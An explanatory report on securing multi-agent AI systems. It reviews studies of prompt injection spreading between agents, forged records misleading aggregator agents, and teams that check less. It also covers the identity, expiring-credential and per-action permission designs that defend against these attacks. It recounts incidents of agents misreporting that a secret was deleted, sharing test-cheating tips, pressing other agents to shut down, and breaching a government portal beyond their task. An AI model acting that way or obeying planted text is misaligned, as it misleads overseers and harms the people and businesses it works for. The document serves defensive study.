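Wang and Mannby then tested defences in a real harness, the software around a model that passes on or refuses its tool calls. Without a defence, the system gave the attacker's answer in 15 of 40 runs. That fell to 3 of 40 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, to 1 of 40 when the system was warned that the files might be unreliable, and to 0 of 40 when the main model read the record itself. These samples are too small to rank the defences. The warning is the easiest to add, but it may have worked because the forgeries contained clues that a suspicious reader could find. Relying on it against a better forgery would be unwise.

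In the simulation, a checking agent that quoted the source eliminated the errors for all three models tested, while one that only stated the right answer protected two of them. This is another reason for agents to send evidence with their conclusions, since a receiving agent can't tell from an assertion's form whether it is correct.

### Teams that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents often check less when they work together. Their November study, which involved no attacker, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran the same Claude model, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

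In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals at once, so they had to decide how far to favour safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the safety gap between teams and single agents using the same model was only 3 points.

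In transcripts of the sepsis runs, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to attempt a fix once they had discovered the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on sepsis, though the connection was weaker on the news task. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts, which adds some uncertainty.

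Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead who could change anyone's code. For the shop, adding a second agent to review refunds may therefore achieve little unless someone makes that agent responsible for the outcome and lets it block the payment.

### Incidents outside controlled tests

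Experiments like these last minutes or hours and follow a plan. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studied six agents that ran continuously for two weeks with their own email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

In one case, someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to adopt rules kept in a document that the outsider could still edit. After later edits, the agent removed people from a chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. When other agents asked about the rules, it shared and explained the document without prompting from the researchers. In another case, a researcher who was not its owner asked the same agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent reported that the secret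 was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox. Any agent that relied on that report would have been misled, even if no attacker had contacted it.

In one encouraging case, an agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases and say they were not trying to estimate failure rates, since one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software kept breaking.

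Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a more ordinary security failure in early 2026. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's main database. Fortune (2026) reported in February that outsiders could obtain the API keys of 1.5 million agents and over 35,000 email addresses. They could also read thousands of private messages, a few of which contained credentials for other services. Wiz said in a statement in TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster* that it told Moltbook immediately and that the team secured the database within hours.

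Okta's *Agents run amok* points out that an outsider with those keys could have posted as somebody else's agent. Other agents would have had no obvious way to notice. The exposed keys made deception possible on a very large scale, but their number does not measure how many agents were actually misled. According to Wiz, Moltbook could not verify which of its "agents" were AI and which were people running scripts.

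In 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of agents going beyond their instructions. In one case, according to Fortune (2026), its agents used a German wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. SiliconANGLE dates their first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it, and backup pages appeared in response. The tips were written by other agents rather than planted by an outside attacker, and they spread through a channel that most threat models would not have included.

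OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question, to report in publications about its models. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting these events, and promised a framework. OpenAI released six incident reports in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under that framework.

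The best-known incident is the breach of Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in September that, according to the Australian government, an OpenAI agent had accessed public and non-public files there. Officials quoted in *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) said the agent was working on a health research task. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about how late the company had disclosed it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been affected.

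On this account, the agent in the Medicare breach exceeded its remit on a legitimate task. The breach should not count as one agent misleading another, although the consequences for the owner of the files are much the same.

### From a test rate to a working system

It is tempting to average the published rates into a single estimate. The trouble is that they are shares of different things.

| Study | What counted as failure | Measured over | Result |
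|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | Agent acts outside its scope | 50 texts per route, highest of three models | 31% through messages, 28% for cascades |
| Qiao and colleagues, A2A tests | Agent reveals a secret or a forbidden file | 5 runs per test | 0% to 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | Agent carries out a planted instruction | Runs in which the agent read it | 0% to 67%, depending on model and type of task |
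| Wang and Mannby, chain | Aggregator gives the wrong answer | 780 questions with the worker under attack | 96% without the source, 0% with it |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Team's work is less safe than a single agent's | About 30 runs per arrangement, no attacker | Gap of 3 to 59 points for one model |

An average can mislead even within one study. The mean success rate across the seven models that Guo and colleagues tested on coding tasks is 16%, but it falls to 8% without Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an organization that uses only one or two models, the mean mostly reflects which other models the researchers included.

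A better approach is to break an attack on the shop into steps and look for evidence on each. Planted text has to reach the support agent, the support agent has to treat it as true, the payments agent has to accept the support agent's claim, and the shop's software has to let the payment through. The chain study suggests that the payments agent is almost certain to accept the claim if it sees nothing else, and very unlikely to accept it if it also sees a trustworthy record. To estimate how often the support agent will treat planted text as true, the shop can use results for its own model and the kind of text it handles, or better, run its own tests.

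None of these experiments measured how often real attackers target a shop, because the researchers planted the text themselves. That rate depends on what attackers could gain and how easily they could carry out the attack. Attackers can also keep trying. Against Claude Opus 5, Guo and colleagues' text succeeded 2.6% of the time in office tasks. If 100 independent attempts each had that chance of success, there would be a 93% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once may well fail again for the same reason, but a determined attacker will change the text.

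Laboratory tasks make some things easier for the attacker than in practice. Wang and Mannby made the main model delegate its reading, when in normal use it might have opened the files itself. Their attack did not work in a code repository, where checking the original took a single search. A real shop may have a manager who notices a strange refund, or a payment company that blocks it.

In other respects, agents face easier conditions in the laboratory than in real use. Most of the experiments used fixed texts, while real attackers adapt, and most ended before a false statement could be stored in an agent's memory and reappear weeks later. The experimenters also decided which agents could communicate, so their tests could miss channels they would not have thought to include, such as a German wiki.

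Incident reports cover some of what the experiments leave out, but they don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. They are also incomplete. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

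## Giving each agent an identity and a credential that expires

To investigate an incident or stop one in progress, a company has to know which agent acted. But logs often record an agent's request exactly as they would record the same request from its user, as South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Securing a group of agents therefore starts with giving each one its own identity and replacing its standing key with a credential that expires when the task ends.

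### Five kinds of identity

Many companies already run ordinary software under service accounts, and the easiest setup is to let all the agents share one. If the shop did this, it could tell from its logs whether an agent or a staff member had acted, but not which agent. All three agents would have the same permissions, so the tracking agent, which reads text from couriers, could issue refunds. The shop would also have to stop all three agents to shut out a compromised one.

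South thinks agents will most likely use an improved service account in the near term, with a token that also includes the agent's model, supplier and version. Whoever runs the server could reasonably use those details to give models different access, because Guo and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they obey planted text.

An agent can also use its user's own login. Its permissions then match the user's, so an employee can't use it to look up salaries they aren't allowed to see. But an agent that only manages the user's calendar can then do everything the user can do, and security staff can't cut it off without locking out the user as well. South recommends a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that is using it. The server can then apply the user's permissions and still record which agent acted.

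In OAuth, a program that asks for access, such as the printing service in Hardt's example, is called a client. A company can register each agent as a separate client with its identity provider, the system that handles the company's logins. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes a service that does this automatically. (AGNTCY is an open-source project, begun at Cisco, for connecting agents.) Each agent gets its own credentials, and administrators can disable a single agent in the system they already use for staff.

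A client is a registered application, though, and an application may run many copies at once. If fifty copies of the support agent are answering customers and one reads planted text, the client ID won't show which one. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, objects that "OAuth authenticates the container" and not what makes the decisions inside it.

With any of these options, the agent usually needs a stored secret to prove who it is, and someone has to put that secret where the agent can find it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for identifying programs that run on a company's servers, avoids the need for a stored secret. When an agent starts, software on those servers checks details such as which platform it is running on and how the company configured it. If these satisfy the company's policy, the software issues the agent a name and a short-lived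 credential with a fresh key, and it renews the credential automatically. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity and bases its recommendations on names of this kind.

SPIFFE depends on control of the servers. A supplier cannot examine the shop's machines, so it has little basis for relying on a name that the shop's own software assigned. AGNTCY's Agent Badge is meant for that situation. It is a verifiable credential, a signed document in a standard format that anyone can check with the issuer's public key. It contains the agent's definition, which for an A2A agent is its Agent Card, and the issuer publishes the badge where outsiders can look it up. A supplier that has never dealt with the shop can confirm that the shop issued the badge and that nobody has altered it since. The supplier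 must still decide whether to trust the issuer, which matters because AGNTCY lets organisations issue identities to themselves. The badge grants no access, so the agent also needs a token.

| Identity | Separates the agent from its user? | Separates it from other agents? | Can another company check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Yes | No | Only with a key it has issued |
| User's own login | No | Only from other users' agents | Only if the user has an account there |
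| Separate OAuth client | Yes | Yes, but not from copies of itself | Only after registration |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | Yes | Yes, and copies can have separate names | Rarely |
| Agent Badge | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trusts the issuer |

A company can use workload credentials and OAuth tokens together. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent prove its identity to the authorisation server with its workload credential instead of a stored password. The server then issues an OAuth token that names the agent as the client and the user as the subject. This is probably the best choice for agents that stay on a company's own servers, because nobody has to store a long-lived secret and the logs show both the agent and the user.

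NIST has asked whether an agent's identifying details should be fixed or last only for a task. For Kasselman and colleagues, an agent's name stays the same for as long as its identity exists, so that an investigator can connect a request in March with one in June, while the credential that proves the name changes often.

### Recognising an agent from another company

OAuth clients have traditionally had to register separately with each service. A client ID from Google doesn't work at GitHub, as Hardt notes in *AAuth Protocol* (2026). If the shop's three agents deal with 40 suppliers, they need 120 registrations, each with a secret that someone has to store and replace. Developers could manage this when a program used a few services they had chosen in advance, but an agent may discover a useful service halfway through a task.

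MCP at first relied on dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself at a public address and immediately receives an ID. This removed the need for manual registration, but South points out that it produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or company, and that an attacker could overwhelm a server with registrations.

In July 2025, Carleton and Parecki proposed *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, which MCP has since adopted. The client's ID is the web address of a short file that describes the client. If a supplier requires a user's approval, the procedure runs as follows:

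1. The shop puts the file on its own website. The file gives the client's ID, its name, and the addresses to which a supplier may send users back after they log in.
2. The agent's software asks the supplier's authorisation server for access and gives the address of the file as its ID.
3. The server logs the user in and fetches the file. It checks that the ID in the file exactly matches the address, and that the return address in the request is on the list. It may also check the shop's domain against a list of domains it trusts.
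4. The server shows the user the client's name and asks for approval.
5. If the user agrees, the server sends back a code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.

The shop now needs three files instead of 120 registrations, and a new supplier needs nothing from the shop in advance. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 recommends this method for clients and servers with no existing relationship. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should use its existing registration details if it has any. Otherwise, it should try a metadata document, then dynamic registration, which the specification now discourages for new software. It should ask the user to type in the details only if all of these fail.

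The file shows that the client's publisher controls a web domain. This is much better than an anonymous registration, because a supplier can block a domain or complain to its owner. Still, anyone can buy a domain with a plausible name. The proof is also weaker for programs on a user's own computer. The sample file in the MCP specification sets no authentication method and sends users back to an address on their own machine, so another program on that machine could present the same ID. A client can prevent this by proving that it holds a private key, but the specification makes this optional. The file also usually describes an application, so fifty copies of the support agent would still share one ID.

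### Issuing a credential for ten minutes

Silverlock's example of the ledger agent allows it ten minutes a night. A standing key would stay valid for the other 1,430 minutes of the day, when the agent has nothing to do. Silverlock instead gives each run its own credential, using two existing OAuth standards. Token exchange (RFC 8693, from 2020) lets a program trade one token for another, and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449, from 2023) ties a token to a cryptographic key. For reading the ledgers, the process could go like this:

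1. The scheduler starts the task. The harness has a pair of cryptographic keys. The model never receives the private key, so planted text can't persuade it to reveal the key.
2. The harness identifies itself to the authorisation server and presents the service's broad credential. It asks for a token that works only at the ledger database and only for reading.
3. The authorisation server compares the request with its policy and issues the new token. The token identifies the agent and the finance team, permits it to read two ledgers, expires in ten minutes, and contains a fingerprint of the harness's public key.
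4. When the model asks to read a ledger, the harness prepares the request and uses the private key to sign a short proof. The proof states the type of request, the address it is going to and the time.
5. The database checks that the token is genuine and current, that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the proof fits the request.
6. After ten minutes, the database refuses the token.

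The narrowing in step 3 depends on the authorisation server's policy. RFC 8693 sets out how a program requests a narrower token, but a carelessly configured server could return one as broad as the original.

DPoP also protects only part of the request. The proof covers the method (such as whether the request is to fetch or submit something) and the address. It doesn't cover the request body, the query parameters (the part of a web address after a question mark) or the arguments of a tool call. Suppose the payments agent submits every refund to the same address and puts the order number and amount in the body. A proof made for $120 on order 81 would also fit a request for $12,000 on another order. The proof covers especially little in MCP, where a server normally receives all its tool calls at one address and the tool's name is in the body.

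Encryption prevents outsiders from changing a request's body on the open network, but software that legitimately handles the unencrypted request could still alter it. Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and gateways often decrypt traffic and encrypt it again. To protect requests along the way, they describe a method of signing whole web requests, HTTP Message Signatures, and a version for workloads that requires the signature to cover a digest of the body. A fault in the harness could also alter a request after something else has approved it. Silverlock's solution is for the harness to finalize the complete request before checking it and then send exactly that version.

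MCP has adopted part of this. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, and a server to reject tokens meant for any other. A token stolen from a calendar server therefore won't give access to the ledgers. But the client still sends it as a bearer token, and the specification does not build on DPoP. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. When the server runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent's software should instead take credentials from its environment, and Silverlock warns that environment variables are one of the places where old keys linger.

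Practice may lag well behind the specification. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and reports that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or replay protection. The survey predates the July specification and partly measured features that MCP has never required, so it doesn't reliably show how many servers accept connections from anyone.

### What a stolen credential is worth

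Suppose a thief copies the ledger agent's credential at a random moment between its issue and its expiry, and nobody notices. The thief's program can read ten records a second.

| Stolen credential | Longest use | Average use | Most records read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 90 days | 45 days | 77.8 million |
| 90-day credential, bound to a key the thief lacks | None | None | None |
| Ten-minute token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
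| Ten-minute token, bound to a key the thief lacks | None | None | None |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from 90 days to ten minutes reduces the exposure by a factor of 12,960. But losing six thousand records is still serious, and most companies could not notice the theft and respond within ten minutes.

Key binding does better on these figures, and it appears to make the lifetime irrelevant when a thief steals only the credential. A thief who also captures a signed proof may be able to reuse it for a short time at the same address, if the server doesn't keep track of the proofs it has seen. If the thief gets the private key too, a bound credential is no better than an unbound one, and a 90-day credential can be misused until it expires. Since companies often keep tokens and keys in the same place, it is wise to use both key binding and short lifetimes.

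The thefts from Drift in August 2025 show why. Drift, owned by the software firm Salesloft, is a chat assistant for company websites. It held OAuth tokens for the Salesforce accounts that customers had connected to it, and many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce. Attackers got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data in bulk, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, including Cloudflare, which published Silverlock's access model a year later.

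The attackers didn't need a password or a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens they used were genuine. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, which is more than 1,700 times the lifetime of a ten-minute token.

Ten-minute tokens might not have prevented the thefts. The tokens that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked included refresh tokens, and a thief with a working refresh token can keep renewing a short-lived token until someone intervenes. Key binding would have helped if the attackers couldn't reach the key, but they were already inside Drift's cloud systems and could have taken a key stored beside the tokens. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in protected hardware where it is available. An intruder might still be able to use such a key while inside the system, but couldn't take it away.

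Okta's experience suggests that even crude binding is useful. The company reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. A system can reasonably refuse a request because of its network location, but shouldn't trust one for that reason.

Some agents work for hours, so developers will still be tempted to use refresh tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the July specification describes how clients can request them for long-running work. If a refresh token outlives the task, the agent has standing authority again, however short-lived its access tokens are. Silverlock's design avoids this by allowing renewal only up to a maximum lifetime for the task.

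Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorisation server. If every task begins with a request to that server, an outage there stops all the agents. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes another cause of outages, credentials that expire because somebody forgot to replace them. Both points seem right, and a company that adopts ten-minute tokens should expect to spend more on keeping its authorisation server running.

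### AAuth and the state of the standards

Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed AAuth, a new protocol for agents. Each running copy of an agent has its own name and signing key. A server called an agent provider issues a token that ties the two together, and the agent signs every request with the key, so it carries no bearer tokens. The agent doesn't have to register with a service in advance, because its first signed request registers it. Each signed request also includes a digest of its body, which DPoP doesn't protect.

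A "person server" represents the user, asks for their consent, and records what the agent did. Services can choose among five arrangements. In the simplest, a service learns which agent is calling and decides for itself what to allow. In the most elaborate, it learns which person the agent acts for and receives a decision from a separate policy server. Three of the five arrangements, including the most elaborate, withhold the agent's name from the service. This protects some privacy, but to find out which of a person's agents had misbehaved, a service would presumably have to ask the person server.

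AAuth is a long way from being a standard. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing there. Hardt posted the first version under its current name on 29 April 2026, the eighth on 17 June and the twelfth on 25 September. The latest expires on 29 March 2027 unless another replaces it. AAuth is useful to experiment with, but it is changing so quickly that building a product on it is risky.

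The IETF seems more inclined to adapt what it already has. Notes from a June meeting of its OAuth group (IETF, 2026) list AAuth as adjacent work and include the question of whether the agent identity proposals could become part of the existing workload identity effort. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues takes that approach, and by September the workload identity group had adopted it and replaced it with a successor. Adoption means the group will develop the text but does not imply approval. Client ID Metadata Documents are also still a draft, although MCP already recommends them.

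NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, to their agents, and invited comments until 2 April. The project would concentrate on agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and the systems they use. It would not initially address "external agents from untrusted sources". For the shop, that excludes customers' personal agents and perhaps those of marketplace sellers, the agents the shop knows least about.

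The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The listing still described the demonstration project as planned. For now, a company that wants to identify agents from outside will have to rely on drafts.

### When a misled agent logs in

Suppose the shop's support agent has its own name, a ten-minute token that lets it request refunds, and a key that never leaves its harness. A customer's email then misleads the agent into reporting that a manager has approved a $120 refund for order 81.

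## Deciding whether each action is allowed

The agent's request passes every identity check. Its token would also let it request a refund on any other order during those ten minutes. A permission attached to an agent has to cover everything the agent's job might involve, so checking that permission can't distinguish a refund that a manager approved from one that a misleading email prompted.

Several recent designs grant permission for each action separately. Each tool call must pass a gate, a test outside the model, before it takes effect. For a refund, the gate can check the order, amount and payee, and permission for one refund doesn't carry over to the next.

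The gate is outside the model because a model can read a rule and still break it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often an agent broke the rules in simulated airline customer service. Their agent ran a fairly small open model and had the airline's policy in its instructions, but 66% of the calls in which it tried to change something broke the policy, or 37% on a looser reading of a clause about customer confirmation. When ordinary software checked each call against rules drawn from the same document, the rate fell from 66% to 2.6%.

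Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Relying on instructions to restrict an agent is even less wise when someone can plant text in what it reads.

### A ceiling fixed before the task starts

Silverlock's Agent Access Model sets the limits before the agent reads anything. Someone responsible for the work writes a task template that lists the permitted operations. For the finance team's ledger agent, these are fetching the settlement report, reading two named ledgers, using the payment processor's support service for certain exceptions, and posting a summary to the finance channel. Every nightly run uses the same template, so the company needs only one template for each kind of task.

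When a run starts, software called the access engine works out the capability ceiling, the most that the agent may do in that task:

ceiling = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ owners' policies

The symbol ∩ means that an operation counts only if it appears on both sides. Suppose the agent service itself has broad access, and the owner of the second ledger has closed it for an audit:

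| Operation | In the template? | Finance team may do it? | Owner allows it? | In the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read second ledger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read staff salaries | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent doesn't inherit the finance team's access to salaries, and an old template doesn't override the ledger's owner. The engine then compares each complete request with the ceiling and refuses anything not listed in it. Nothing that happens during the run can raise the ceiling, so if the work needs more authority, somebody has to authorise a new task.

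A template can also make the operations themselves narrow. The ledger agent has no general tool for sending messages. It can only request that the software post a stored result. That result contains a status and some totals, with a size limit and no space for free text, so a misled model could not paste the account history into it.

For the shop, a template for handling one complaint could permit one refund, of up to $200, on the order in question. That would remove the risk of losing $7,200 a minute to refunds on other orders. It would not stop the unapproved $120 refund on order 81, since refunding that order is within the task.

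Silverlock's example has the same gap. Text planted in a ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, and the ceiling doesn't block this because it includes the support service. The design therefore also needs the Trust Ratchet, which withdraws permissions before protected data reaches the agent.

The ceiling also assumes a single principal. If an agent serves a channel where Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, it can leak those figures in an answer to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both may see is safe but makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution. The Agent Access Model is a published design, without measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

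### Fixed rules and an AI judge

Google's Beyond Zero, which Valente and Zalewski described in May 2026, also decides on individual actions, but it gives an AI system a large part in the decision. Fixed rules set a minimum that always applies. On top of them is a reasoning engine that considers whether an action makes sense for this person or agent at this moment. (The paper calls the rules the "floor" and the engine the "ceiling", which is a different use of the word from Silverlock's.)

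The engine has to decide on each request quickly, so AI systems do much of the work in advance. They use personnel and project records to establish each person's job and current assignments, and they classify documents by sensitivity. When a request arrives, the engine can compare these stored facts with the rules. A slower analysis covers longer periods of activity and might detect, for example, someone opening 500% more files than their colleagues.

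The engine can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge is a request for more evidence, such as a written justification, a touch on a security key, a manager's approval or a photograph of the user's face.

In the paper's main example, an internal agent called SalesGenie tries to open a secret strategy document while acting for an employee who handles financial services accounts in the US Northeast. BeyondCorp allows the request because the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports. Beyond Zero also takes into account that the document has the highest sensitivity rating, that only the strategy and finance teams normally use it, and that the employee has recently tried to reach other material unrelated to their job. A rule requires anyone opening such a document to have a relevant work assignment, which the employee lacks.

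The employee now faces two challenges. They must confirm that they intended the agent to open the document, and they must get approval from the team that owns it. The employee fails both, and the slower analysis finds signs that someone is trying to take data out, so the system suspends the employee's access.

The decision here comes from a fixed rule about work assignments, but AI supplied the facts that the rule depends on. If the AI had rated the document as routine, the rule would not have applied. The choice of challenge also matters, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything. The useful challenges for agents are therefore those that only a person can meet.

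SalesGenie is a hypothetical case. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) reports that Google's early prototypes and deployments were getting better at detecting abuse of access, but gives no figures.

### A signed permission for one call

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, built a gate for MCP and tested it. In their system the agent has no lasting permission to use a tool. Whenever the model proposes a call, a wrapper around the agent's tools sends the details to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a capability token, a signed grant that names the permitted action and resource. A gateway in front of the tool checks the token before passing on the call. The token has thirteen fields:

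| Fields | What they fix |
|---|---|
| Token identifier, audit reference | Which token this is, and which logged decision produced it |
| Agent, session | Who may use it, and during which session |
| Action, resource, declared intent | What the call may do, to what, and for what stated purpose |
| Issue time, expiry, call budget | When it is valid, and for how many calls |
| Trust score | The agent's score at the time of issue |
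| Prerequisites, forbidden combinations | What the agent must already hold, and what it may not hold as well |

The engine issues a token only if seven conditions are true:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where the system puts agents after repeated suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the payee of a transfer, come from an acceptable source.
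4. The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token, from the same session, for each prerequisite.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

The declared intent is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a misled model can describe a theft as paying a bill. The source of the arguments is harder to fake. The policy writer marks the user's instruction and certain fields as trusted, and free text from outside as untrusted. AgentCap records which sources each value appeared in. The engine refuses a payment if the payee's account number appeared only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the number also appeared in a trusted source.

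Suresh and Gao's banking policy, for example, accepts two purposes for sending money, paying a bill and sending a payment. The agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8 and must already have obtained permission to check the balance. The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Suppose a user asks the agent to send $50 to a friend's account, but a note planted in the transaction history gives a different account number. If the agent uses the planted number, its stated purpose and trust score still meet the policy, but the engine blocks the transfer because the number does not appear in any trusted source.

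The rule protects only the choice of payee, so a misled agent could still send the friend the wrong amount. The token's fields don't include the payee or the amount, so the system relies on the wrapper to send the same payment the engine checked. Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted.

The shop could use this method to require an approval number from the manager's own records. The check would then usually reject an approval that the support agent had invented or misread. But it checks each value separately, so it would also accept a genuine approval number for order 18 in a request about order 81. The payment software would still have to confirm that the number belonged to order 81.

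AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after suspicious events, which include its own refusals. By default the score starts at 0.8, and each anomaly reduces it by 30%:

0.8 → 0.560 → 0.392 → 0.274

After the second anomaly the agent can no longer change anything. After the third, its score is below 0.3, and the system revokes all its permissions and sandboxes it. Recovery is slow, because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

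These settings look harsh for payments. The banking rule requires a score of 0.8, so a single anomaly blocks further transfers, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes in a row to return to that score. An honest agent could lose its ability to pay because the policy failed to mark a legitimate source as trusted. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and found that it took between one and ten anomalies for an agent to be sandboxed. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which went through, so the test is too small to show how often honest agents would be locked out.

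### How AgentCap did on two benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that puts an agent in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank. The user gives the agent a task, such as paying a bill, and an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. The benchmark pairs each task with each attacker's goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and nine goals make 144 cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because the planted text might mislead it too.

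*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Of the instructions, 30 cause direct harm, such as unlocking a door, and 32 steal data. The agent receives the result of its first tool call with the attack already inside, and is tested on what it does next rather than on a whole task.

Suresh and Gao ran all of InjecAgent and a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases:

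| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task done under attack, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Its checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o either asked only for a written reply, which involves no tool call, or used arguments and sources that the policy did not cover.

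Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in completed tasks mean little. The drop from 33% to zero is much too large to be chance, but it is weaker evidence than 949 independent successes would be. The same few attacker goals recur throughout the benchmark, and a rule that blocks a goal once will usually block it again.

A bigger caveat is that Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for these benchmarks from the tool descriptions and the list of user tasks. They froze the policies before the test and included no rules that match particular attack texts. This is a fair way to test the mechanism, but a company writing a policy doesn't know what future requests will be, so it should expect to block more legitimate work than these figures suggest.

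The tests also used a fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to add new attacks aimed at each defence, and Suresh and Gao leave that for future work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it examined used template attacks, and warned that this gives a false sense of security. Some tasks are also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the planted text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

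Yu and colleagues' gate let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who were already in the transaction history. On the banking tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79% to 71%. It refused to pay the same bill even when the bill was legitimate, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself. Any business that pays new suppliers from their invoices will have this problem. It will probably need a separate, trusted process for adding a supplier before an agent can pay one.

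### Smaller powers or better judgement

Silverlock observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes reducing the agent's powers so that there is less to judge.

Fixed limits are useful because people can read them beforehand, they give the same result every time, and planted text can't loosen them. They are also fast to check. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt an existing system in which a language model reads the conversation before each important call, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average. Their own gate decides in microseconds without calling a model.

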